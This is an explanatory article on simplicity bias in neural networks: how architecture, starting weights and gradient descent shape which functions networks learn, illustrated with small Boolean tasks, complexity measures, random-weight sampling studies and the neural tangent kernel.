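# Simplicity bias in neural networks and what small training tasks show about architectures

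## What a few labels leave undecided

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions when more complicated ones would fit equally well. Modern networks have enough capacity to fit their data in many different ways, yet they usually give sensible answers on new inputs. A preference for simple functions is one of the main explanations. How strong that preference is, and in which sense of "simple" it holds, depends partly on the network's architecture, the fixed wiring a designer chooses before training. To compare architectures, researchers train networks on very small tasks that specify only a small part of the function, then check what each network has learned for the rest.

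### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a string of zeros and ones, which passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the *activation function*, to the sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The last layer produces the output. The same network computes a different function if its weights are changed.

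Training adjusts a network's weights, which start out random. The network computes answers for the training examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far those answers are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss gives how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the calculation, often many thousands of times. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Inputs outside the training set don't affect the loss or the weight updates.

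The experiments repeatedly use four architectures. In an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network), every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. Each input position has its own weights, and the connections don't encode which positions are neighbours.

A *convolutional network* applies the same small set of weights across the whole input. A unit in an early layer receives input from only a small neighbourhood, and a network that has learned to detect a pattern in one corner of an image can detect it in every other corner too.

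Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time, using the same weights at every step to update a memory that they carry forward. The *LSTM* (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much of the new element it writes into memory.

The *Transformer*, the architecture behind most current language models, processes all the elements of a sequence together. At each position, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant the other positions are and mixes in their contents in proportion to those scores. A small MLP then processes the result. Attention by itself ignores order, so designers usually add a code for each position. The same data can therefore reach two architectures in different forms. In the experiments in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), the MLP received each input as a single vector,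 while the Transformer received one token per input coordinate and answered at the last position.

### Four labels, sixteen functions

There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111. A Boolean function gives each of them a 0 or a 1, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose we train a network on labels for only four strings, with 000 and 011 labeled 0 and 100 and 111 labeled 1. Each of the other four strings could have either label, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 functions fit the training data perfectly.

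Two of the sixteen functions are easy to describe. One copies the first bit and ignores the rest. The other is parity, which gives 1 when the number of ones in the string is odd.

| Input | Label | Copy the first bit | Parity of all three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | none | 1 | 0 |
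| 110 | none | 1 | 0 |

They agree on every labelled string and disagree on every other one.

An MLP with one hidden layer of three ReLU units can either copy the first bit or compute parity, depending on its weights. To copy, one unit passes the first bit to the output and all other weights are zero. To compute parity, each unit adds up the three bits. The first unit outputs the sum, the second outputs any excess over 1, and the third outputs any excess over 2. The output layer multiplies these by 1, −2 and 2 and adds the results. A string with two ones gives 2 − 2 = 0, and a string with three gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Both sets of weights reproduce the four labels exactly, so if the loss is the squared error, the loss and its gradient are zero in both cases, and gradient descent would not change either set.

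An in-distribution test, which uses newly drawn inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, cannot distinguish copying the first bit from taking the parity of the first three. The last two bits agree in all four labelled strings, so they also agree in every test string, and both rules score 100%. With three bits, such a test can only repeat the training strings, but the problem remains even with plenty of new data. If we add seventeen irrelevant bits and still require the second and third bits to agree, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible strings, nearly all of them new to the network, and both rules still score 100%. If copying is the true rule, parity scores 50% on strings drawn evenly from all possibilities and 0% on those whose second and third bits differ.

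An experimenter can use the unlabelled strings as probe inputs. The candidate functions disagree on them, so the network's answers show which function it has learned. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) uses a similar task with one more bit. Its networks had to learn rules such as "the first feature is 0 and the third is 1" from 5, 10 or 15 examples, drawn from sixteen objects with four binary features each. Five labels on distinct objects leave 2,048 possible functions, ten leave 64, and fifteen still leave two. When networks started from random weights and trained for 200 steps, their accuracy varied widely between architectures. Networks first trained on many other rules of the same kind, a procedure called meta-learning, performed about equally well whatever their architecture. Architecture can therefore strongly affect how a network answers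 where the labels leave the answer undecided, but earlier training can outweigh that effect.

The starting weights can also matter. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) tests Transformers on four Boolean tasks whose training data leave out a whole region of the input space. It reports that changing only the initialisation changed how the networks extended the rule into that region.

### Three claims under one name

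A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. Linear models are the clearest example. Teney (2024) notes in *Neural Redshift* that they can learn from few examples but generalise correctly only when the target is linear. On the three-bit task, a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, can compute seven of the sixteen fitting functions, including copying but not parity. More training would not change this, because the model cannot express the other nine.

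Neural networks are far less restricted, and their inductive bias is a preference among the functions they can represent. *Simplicity bias* is a preference for functions that are simple under some stated measure. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) adds to its definition that the network may favor simple solutions over more robust ones. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, point to architectural choices, especially the activation function, as the source of the bias, and suggest that gradient descent may reinforce it.

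That much is common ground. But the literature attaches the name to at least three claims, which need different experiments and can come apart.

One claim is about weights before any training: most settings of the weights compute simple functions. To check it on the three-bit task, draw random weights many times, discard every draw that gets one of the four labels wrong, and count how often each of the sixteen functions turns up among the rest. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, set out the reasoning with Bayes' rule. Write P(f) for the probability that random weights compute the function f, and P(S) for the probability that they reproduce the labels S. Then for every f that fits,

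P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

and for every other f the probability is zero. P(S) is the same for all sixteen. If random weights compute copying ten times as often as parity, the ratio is still ten to one after the labels have come in, so the labels decide which functions remain and the wiring decides the odds among them. Teney finds that random ReLU networks overwhelmingly compute slowly varying functions.

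Another claim is that networks learn simple functions early in training and complicated ones later. To test this, the experimenter saves the network at intervals and records which function it computes each time. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts a finding of this sort, in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a highly nonlinear network had learned early in training. Even within this claim, there is more than one idea of simplicity. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying training rather than finished models, describes networks that learn the differences between class averages first, then the correlations between inputs, and only later finer statistics. It distinguishes this ordering, which concerns the data, from *spectral bias*, which concerns the learned function and is the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly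 varying ones. Neither simply generalises the other. The paper also raises the possibility that simplicity itself may not determine the order, and that networks first learn whatever patterns occur disproportionately often, while natural data happen to contain many patterns with a simple description. A task with designed inputs can separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency, because the experimenter sets the frequencies.

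The remaining claim is that a trained network relies on the simplest feature that suffices for the labels. The four probe inputs in the three-bit task test this directly. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* also recounts a larger experiment, which used data with two coordinates, each sufficient to separate the classes. A single threshold separated them on one coordinate, while on the other they lay in three alternating bands. Networks trained with SGD used the coordinate with the single threshold, even when the gap between the classes was narrower there. This claim has the most direct practical importance because the simple feature may be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the training labels but fails when conditions change.

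Whether a bias in a network's random starting weights survives training depends on the training procedure, so a network that starts simple and passes through simple functions may not stay simple. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained one convolutional architecture on a standard image data set and varied only the scale of its random starting weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, every scale led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training data, but test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst scales. Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, removed most of this difference.

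Learning simple functions first also doesn't guarantee a simple result. When a simple function already fits every label, as copying does in the example, training is unlikely to move on to a more complicated one. One extra label, 1 for 001, would rule out copying, and the network would have to learn another function to fit the labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that Transformers and LSTMs both moved from simpler to more complicated functions as they fitted random labels, but the Transformers ended at much simpler ones. An experiment that measured only learning order would have found the same tendency in both.

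### What counts as simple

Paren observes that "simple" has no agreed definition and lists more than half a dozen candidates. Experiments with small tasks mostly use four of them.

*Sensitivity* is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output, for an input chosen at random. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, write it as a sum over the n bits:

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ].

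For copying, flipping the first bit always changes the output and flipping either of the others never does, so the sum is 1. For parity, every flip changes the output, so the sum is 3. Majority, which outputs the value that at least two of the three bits have, has a sum of 1.5, because flipping a bit changes the output only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Majority does not fit the labels in the example, but majority with the second bit inverted does, and it has the same sensitivity. Of the sixteen functions that fit, copying alone has the lowest sensitivity and parity alone has the highest. Some papers, including Bhattamishra's, divide by the number of bits, which makes the sensitivity of parity 1 for strings of any length.

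*Frequency*, or polynomial degree, measures how rapidly a function varies. On continuous inputs, a low-frequency function changes slowly as the input moves. For bits, O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, write every function as a polynomial, after replacing 0 with +1 and 1 with −1. Copying is then x₁ and parity is x₁x₂x₃, while majority is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree is the number of bits in the largest product, so copying has degree 1, while majority and parity both have degree 3. Sensitivity is the average size of the products, each weighted by the square of its coefficient. For majority, the single bits carry ¾ of the weight and the triple product carries ¼, so the sensitivity is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Sensitivity therefore distinguishes majority from parity even though they have the same degree.

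The result also depends on the arithmetic the polynomial uses. O'Donnell and Tan point out that parity has degree 1 under addition modulo 2, because it is then x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Majority needs products of two bits, so it has degree 2 and is more complicated than parity by this measure.

The *number of linear pieces* describes the boundary between inputs labeled 0 and inputs labeled 1. Paren credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with defining a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to make full use of that feature. If the eight strings are placed at the corners of a cube, one cut parallel to a face separates the two labels for copying, and one tilted cut separates them for majority. Parity takes three parallel cuts, because the label changes each time the number of ones increases by one.

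| Measure | Copy | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Polynomial degree, ordinary arithmetic | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Polynomial degree, modulo 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Parallel flat cuts through the cube | 1 | 1 | 3 |

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to transmit something under a stated code. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) use a two-part code, which adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to state the labels once the receiver has the rule. Suppose a simple rule gets 90% of the labels right. Correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label. A perfect rule that takes 100 more bits to state gives a longer total description up to about 213 labels and a shorter one after that. Under this code, which rule counts as "simplest" depends on the amount of data, and more data can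 justify a more complicated rule. A related code will be used to score sequence models on very short training sets.

In the three-bit example both rules make no errors, so only their description lengths can separate them, and three bits are too few for that difference to mean much. Any of the 256 functions can be sent as a table of eight bits, and which rule has the shorter program depends on the programming language. With twenty bits, description length becomes more informative, but it can disagree with sensitivity. The table for an arbitrary function now has 1,048,576 entries, while parity still has a program of a line or two: go through the string and switch between two states at every 1. Parity is therefore one of the simplest functions on twenty bits by description length, even though its sensitivity is 20, the highest possible. A function with random entries averages 10. Bhattamishra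 and colleagues state that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but that the converse can fail.

How simple a function is depends on the machine that computes it, and so on the architecture. An automaton that reads bits in order, much as a recurrent network does, needs only two states to compute the parity of the whole string. It needs more for the parity of a few chosen positions, because it has to keep track of where it is. Bhattamishra and colleagues expect the reverse for the kinds of circuit that theorists have related to Transformers. Because a function can be simple for one architecture and complicated for another, there is no single scale for comparing how strongly the two are biased toward simplicity.

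Paren treats the disagreement as less serious, because all these measures reflect the information needed to describe a function and so probably correlate except on carefully constructed functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues provide some support for this. They computed four measures for random networks on seven-bit strings and found that sensitivity correlated significantly with the other three. But small tasks consist of carefully constructed functions, especially parity, and on these the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion.

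For large networks with image or text inputs, none of the four is easy to compute exactly, so researchers use stand-ins. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, fit a polynomial to the network's output along a straight line between two data points, then add up the degrees of its terms, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient. Cruder stand-ins measure only how much the output changes when the input does. Chang and colleagues show that these can mislead, because a large change may come from a complicated function or from a simple one with large outputs. Their measure compares the network's response to coarse image structure with its response to fine detail.

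### Few labels and sparse functions

The word "sparse" has two largely unrelated meanings in this literature. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), which compares children with neural networks, uses "sparse data" to mean few examples. In work on Boolean functions, "sparse" usually describes the target. A *k-sparse function*, or k-junta, depends on at most k of its n input bits, however many examples the learner receives. Peters and colleagues, for instance, train on the majority of 5 chosen bits out of 20, using 2,000 examples.

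Copying the first bit is as sparse as a function can be without being constant. The parity of three bits is sparse on strings of length forty, but not on strings of length three, where it depends on every bit. A sparse function that depends on k bits has low sensitivity for its length, since at most k single-bit flips can change its output.

The tasks differ just as much in their labels. In the three-bit task, half the inputs have labels, and the experiment examines what the network predicts for the other half. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave their networks 30,000 labelled strings to learn the parity of 4 bits among 40. That is a minute fraction of the roughly 10¹² possible strings, so countless functions fit the labels. But there are only 91,390 ways to choose 4 positions out of 40, and about 17 bits of information are enough to identify one. For a learner that considered only parities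 of four bits, 30,000 labels would be far more than enough. A network that fails there has missed the one short rule that fits. In the three-bit task, copying and parity both fit the labels given, so neither is a mistake until the other four labels are specified.

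## Functions computed by networks with random weights

If networks are biased towards simple functions before any training, networks with random weights should show this bias. To test this, an experimenter draws every weight from a fixed distribution, runs the network on all possible inputs and records the outputs. After many millions of repetitions, the experimenter plots how often each function appeared against its complexity. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the term *parameter-function map* for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and the experiment measures how much the share of settings varies between functions.

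The probability of each function can be worked out by hand for a single unit with three input bits, where 0 is written as −1 and 1 as +1. The unit has three weights and no constant, and it outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive. Each weight is drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1. Half the time, one weight is larger in size than the other two together, and the unit copies or inverts that bit. Otherwise, it computes a majority, possibly with some bits inverted. There are six functions that copy or invert a bit and eight majorities, so each of the six has a probability of 1/12 and each majority 1/16. Copying the first bit is more common than any one majority because more of the possible weights produce it.

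Three functions remain after discarding every draw that doesn't match the four labels used earlier, which are 0 for 000 and 011 and 1 for 100 and 111. Copying the first bit accounts for 40% of the remaining draws, and two majority functions with one inverted bit account for 30% each. The ratio of copying to either majority function is still 4 to 3.

### Seven-bit functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the experiment on strings of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions on them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, which can compute almost all of these functions. They drew between ten million and ten billion settings of the weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, and the choice of distribution made very little difference.

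The frequencies of the functions across ten billion draws closely followed Zipf's law. The function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but that is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws cover only about the top ten orders.

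Each function's complexity was scored by writing its 128 outputs as one string, in the numerical order of the inputs, and applying the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which builds a dictionary of the chunks in the string. A string with repeating patterns needs few chunks, so it gets a low score. All the functions that appeared often had low scores.

They had predicted this from a result in algorithmic information theory, which bounds the probability of a function f by its complexity K(f):

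P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. The idea behind the bound is that anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of weights could assign short codes to common functions and long codes to rare ones. A function that appears once in a thousand draws then needs only about ten bits, plus a description of the network. A common function therefore cannot have a very long shortest description.

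The bound sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, so simple functions can still be rare. Parity, for example, has a short program but could be very hard to find at random. The bound would also hold if every function were equally likely, so it doesn't prove on its own that networks are biased. It is also informative only if the network takes much less space to describe than the functions do, which is doubtful for functions of seven bits, since a plain table of outputs takes only 128 bits. The sampling experiment is therefore stronger evidence of bias.

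The finding that common functions are simple would be circular if "simple" just meant "common in this architecture". The Lempel-Ziv score avoids this because it depends only on the table of outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern using the size of the smallest Boolean expression for each function and two measures of how the output responds to flipped bits. The measures correlate with one another but detect different regularities, and it is still unclear which best captures the regularities of real data.

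### Architectures that prefer complicated functions

Those networks all used ReLU units. Teney repeated the experiment with other components, using MLPs that take two continuous inputs. Evaluating such a network on a regular grid produces a greyscale image of its function, which can be scored for average frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. The three scores correlated closely.

Random ReLU networks scored low on all three complexity measures at every depth and weight size tested, and their scores barely varied between draws. Networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, also scored low, although their complexity rose slightly with depth and larger weights. The complexity of networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units rose much more. This difference arises partly from how each unit responds to scaling. Doubling the weights and constant of a ReLU unit doubles its output without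 changing the function's shape. Doubling those of a tanh unit, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, makes the transition between those levels steeper.

Other design choices also affected complexity, though width did not. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity near the lowest levels at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.

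Teney also built a network that was not biased toward any frequency, using a layer of sine units that each had one fixed frequency. With random weights, the network computed functions that looked like white noise. It could be trained by gradient descent but was useless in practice.

Simplicity bias therefore depends on the architecture. Each architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, which is usually low in the architectures that people have kept using. Teney suggests that this helps explain why ReLU, residual connections and normalisation became standard. The usual explanation is only that they make training numerically stable. The three complexity measures did not capture all of an architecture's inductive bias, because they missed distinctive patterns produced by different activation functions.

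### A few simple functions against many complicated ones

Even if each simple function is more common than each complicated one, a random network can be more likely to compute a complicated function, because there are far more of them. In the three-bit example, each copying function is more likely than each majority function, but a random network is as likely to compute some copying function as some majority function. For longer strings, the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

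Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured both sides of this balance for seven-bit functions. They used tanh MLPs with ten layers of 40 units each. They chose tanh because the spread of the random weights, σ_w, changes the strength of the bias in tanh networks but barely affects it in ReLU networks.

At σ_w = 1, where the network behaves much like a ReLU network, the probability of an individual function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so a random network was roughly equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. At σ_w = 8, random networks mostly computed complicated functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. Each of the simplest functions had a probability of only about 3 in 10¹⁴, which made it too rare to expect in a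 sample of 10⁸ draws.

The claim that most settings of the weights compute simple functions is thus too strong for this network, even at σ_w = 1. It fits Teney's ReLU networks, nearly all of which had low complexity scores, but those networks had two continuous inputs and a different kind of complexity score. In both experiments, random weights produce simple functions vastly more often than choosing uniformly from all possible functions would. About half of all seven-bit functions have the highest possible complexity.

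The training labels rule out most functions that are wrong on many inputs. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits the labels of m randomly chosen inputs with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 labels, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits them all about once in 850 times, and one that is wrong on half does so about once in 2 × 10¹⁹. If the true rule is simple and random weights give simple functions reasonably often, most networks that fit the labels compute the true rule or a close neighbour. But if random weights nearly always give complicated functions, most of the networks that fit compute complicated functions that match the labels by luck.

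Mingard and colleagues tested this by training networks on 64 of the 128 strings until they made no errors, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. Plain SGD often fails to fit such functions, so they used a variant that more often selects examples the network gets wrong. On the remaining 64 strings, networks with σ_w = 1 did much better than those with σ_w = 8 when the target was simple, and both did badly when the target was very complicated. The σ_w = 1 networks usually ended up with a function simpler than the target, and the σ_w = 8 networks with a more complicated one. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training strings did no better than chance.

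Changing σ_w also changes how gradient descent moves through the weights, so the difference in test error alone doesn't show that the initial bias caused it. Mingard and colleagues provided better evidence by predicting the complexity distribution of trained networks. They multiplied the complexity distribution of random networks by the chance of fitting the labels, and the result matched the main features of the distribution after training, across three targets and several training-set sizes.

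### From random weights to trained networks

That prediction assumes that gradient descent finds each function about as often as we would get it by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the labels. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption on images and text in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digits. They identified each learned function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were about 10³⁰ possible functions.

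They trained the network a million times from new random weights, stopping each run when it first classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They compared these counts with how often each function appears among networks with random weights that fit the same labels. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 labels would take far too long, so they used a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical description of an infinitely wide network with random weights, which let them condition on the labels and draw a million functions directly.

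The two methods gave closely matching probabilities. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both, and their two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Correlations were also strong or reasonable for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, and several other optimisers.

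Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual images gave a good estimate of how often several were wrong together. Much of the match between SGD and random sampling on hundreds of function probabilities therefore follows from a match on about a hundred error rates. It is informative that both methods produce networks that tend to get the same images wrong, but this is much less surprising than separate agreement on each of 10³⁰ possible functions would be.

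The match also weakened when the labels were noisy. After the experimenters randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the random-sampling probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for random sampling. The experimenters' explanation is that gradient descent tends to find the largest region of weights that fit the training data, as long as the regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Noisy labels make the sizes more equal, so details of the training procedure have more influence.

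In the earlier seven-bit experiments, Valle Pérez and colleagues also found close agreement when training on 118 of the 128 strings. But the correlation was significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights for the Gaussian process.

When comparing architectures, the size of the remaining differences matters more than the overall match, because a difference that is negligible on the scale of 10³⁰ functions can be larger than the difference between two architectures. Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others, and their method is meant to answer the first question. When they changed only the number of examples per training step, from 32 to 512, the MLP's average error on MNIST rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. On the clothing pictures, the error was 2.11% for the MLP, 2.25% for a plain convolutional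 network, and 1.96% for a convolutional network with pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch.

### The volume hypothesis

The *volume hypothesis* holds that, of all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume. If so, gradient descent generalises well mainly because good solutions are the easiest to find. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) try to reconcile two tests of it that gave contradictory results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until the network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and simulation methods from molecular dynamics, and found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as carefully trained ones, or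 better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used convolutional networks whose weights could only be −1 or +1, so the number of possible weight settings was finite, but still enormous because even the smallest network had 75,958 weights. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is. It favours moves toward combinations it estimates to be rare, and refines the estimate until it visits all combinations about equally often. Some runs took more than three weeks.

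The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of their smallest network on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives 10%. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at each step.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
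|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Sampling weights at random gives far better accuracy than guessing, so the architecture and labels account for much of the accuracy without gradient descent. Gradient descent still improves accuracy considerably, especially with 30 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that its advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the amount of data grows, and that this reconciles the earlier results.

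The results clearly support that conclusion between 30 and 300 images, where the gap between random sampling and training shrank for all three networks on both data sets. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap to full gradient descent shrank in five of six cases, but the gap to SGD grew in three of six. The trend also depends on how the advantage of training is measured. On MNIST, the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors with random sampling as with gradient descent at 30 images, and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment shows that the amount of data matters, but it doesn't establish that the advantage of training would disappear with more data.

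Pakman and colleagues' result also doesn't directly contradict the 2020 comparison, in which random sampling had a slightly lower error than SGD. That study used 10,000 images, two classes and an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide, while Pakman and colleagues counted settings of finite networks with two-valued weights. They argue that results for infinite width don't carry over directly to practical networks. Their own results may not carry over directly to networks with ordinary weights either, because they only studied two-valued ones.

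They also regard volume as a poor basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a function generalises well depends on the true rule, so saying that good solutions fill most of the space partly restates what needs explaining. A bias toward simple functions can be defined without referring to the true rule, and they think this bias leads to large volumes of good solutions when the true rule is simple.

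### How much of the starting point survives

The seven-bit experiments changed the bias by changing the spread of the starting weights, but under some training procedures that spread has no lasting effect. In experiments by Das and colleagues, networks trained with plain SGD at a low learning rate kept a strong dependence on the starting scale. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the dependence essentially unchanged. A ten times higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights shrank the difference between scales to 0.3 percentage points. A well-tuned standard recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, removed it entirely and reached 94.2% accuracy.

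This limits what we can infer from the σ_w experiment, since a difference between starting scales may vanish under ordinary training. It is weaker evidence about biases that come from the architecture, because every run used the same one. These networks also had batch normalisation, which largely cancels the effect of weight size on the function a network computes. The differences under plain SGD therefore probably arose more because small steps barely change large weights than because some networks started out simpler than others.

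### What sampling can show about large networks

Direct counting works only when the same function appears more than once. To get repeats, Mingard and colleagues used at most 100 test images, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. If the most common set of answers on 100 images has a probability of 1%, and errors on different images are independent, the most common set on 10,000 similar images would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

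For larger problems, researchers have to estimate probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network, recorded how each labelled 1,000 photographs, and used a Gaussian process to estimate the probability of each labelling. The more probable labellings had fewer photographs close to the boundary between classes. This extends the finding to a realistic architecture, but only for functions on those 1,000 photographs. The Gaussian process also leaves out *feature learning*, the way a finite network changes its internal representation of the data during training. The 2023 study lists feature learning among the effects its methods are unlikely to explain, and suggests that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from inductive biases other than simplicity.

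Sampling remains useful for comparing architectures because it removes the optimiser from the comparison, and Bhattamishra and colleagues used it to compare random Transformers and LSTMs. But the ranking it gives may not hold after training. With 300 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues' deeper network was the most accurate of three under random sampling, at 70.5%, but the least accurate under gradient descent, at 78.8%, against 83.2% and 84.1% for the others. Its trained accuracy varied by almost six points between runs, so its last place is uncertain, but its lead under random sampling did not carry over to training.

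## What gradient descent adds to the bias

Sampling random weights shows which functions an architecture produces often, but it leaves out training. Gradient descent adds its own bias because it reduces some parts of the error much faster than others. The order in which these parts shrink depends on the architecture. When several functions fit the training labels, this order can also affect which one the network learns.

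### Why networks learn some components first

A training step that corrects the output for one example changes weights that other inputs use too. The *neural tangent kernel* measures this side effect for a pair of inputs x and x′:

K(x, x′) = Σ_w (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all the weights w. If K is large, raising the output for x also raises it for x′. When the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the list e of errors on the training inputs changes over time as

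de/dt = −K e,

where K now stands for the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs.

Normally K changes as the weights change. But if the weights move so little that the output stays close to a linear function of them, K is nearly constant and the equation has a simple solution. The errors split into components, each a fixed pattern across the training inputs, and each component shrinks at its own rate λᵢ:

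eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢt).

At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has about 0.7% of its error left, since exp(−5) is 0.0067. A component with λ = 0.01 still has about 95% left and doesn't reach 0.7% until t = 500, so a network that stops training at t = 5 has barely learned it.

The labels determine how much error each component starts with, but they don't affect the rates. The rates depend on the inputs and on K, which comes from the network's architecture and starting weights.

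The three-bit strings make this concrete. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, quote a formula for the kernel of a very wide MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs and |x| is the length of x,

K(x, x′) = |x| |x′| [2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π.

If we write the bits as −1 and +1 and train on all eight strings, the components are the products of bits from the polynomial expansion, and the formula gives a rate for each. The formula leaves out the constant that each unit normally adds, but we can include it by giving every string a fourth entry that is always 1. In this table, the rates are scaled so that the rate for a single bit is 1.

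| Component | Rate without constants | Rate with constants |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for every string | 1.59 | 2.13 |
| One bit (copying) | 1 | 1 |
| Product of two bits | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Product of three bits (parity) | 0 | 0.07 |

With constants, the MLP learns copying about 14 times as fast as parity. By the time an error in copying had shrunk to 0.7% of its starting size, an error in parity would still be at 71%.

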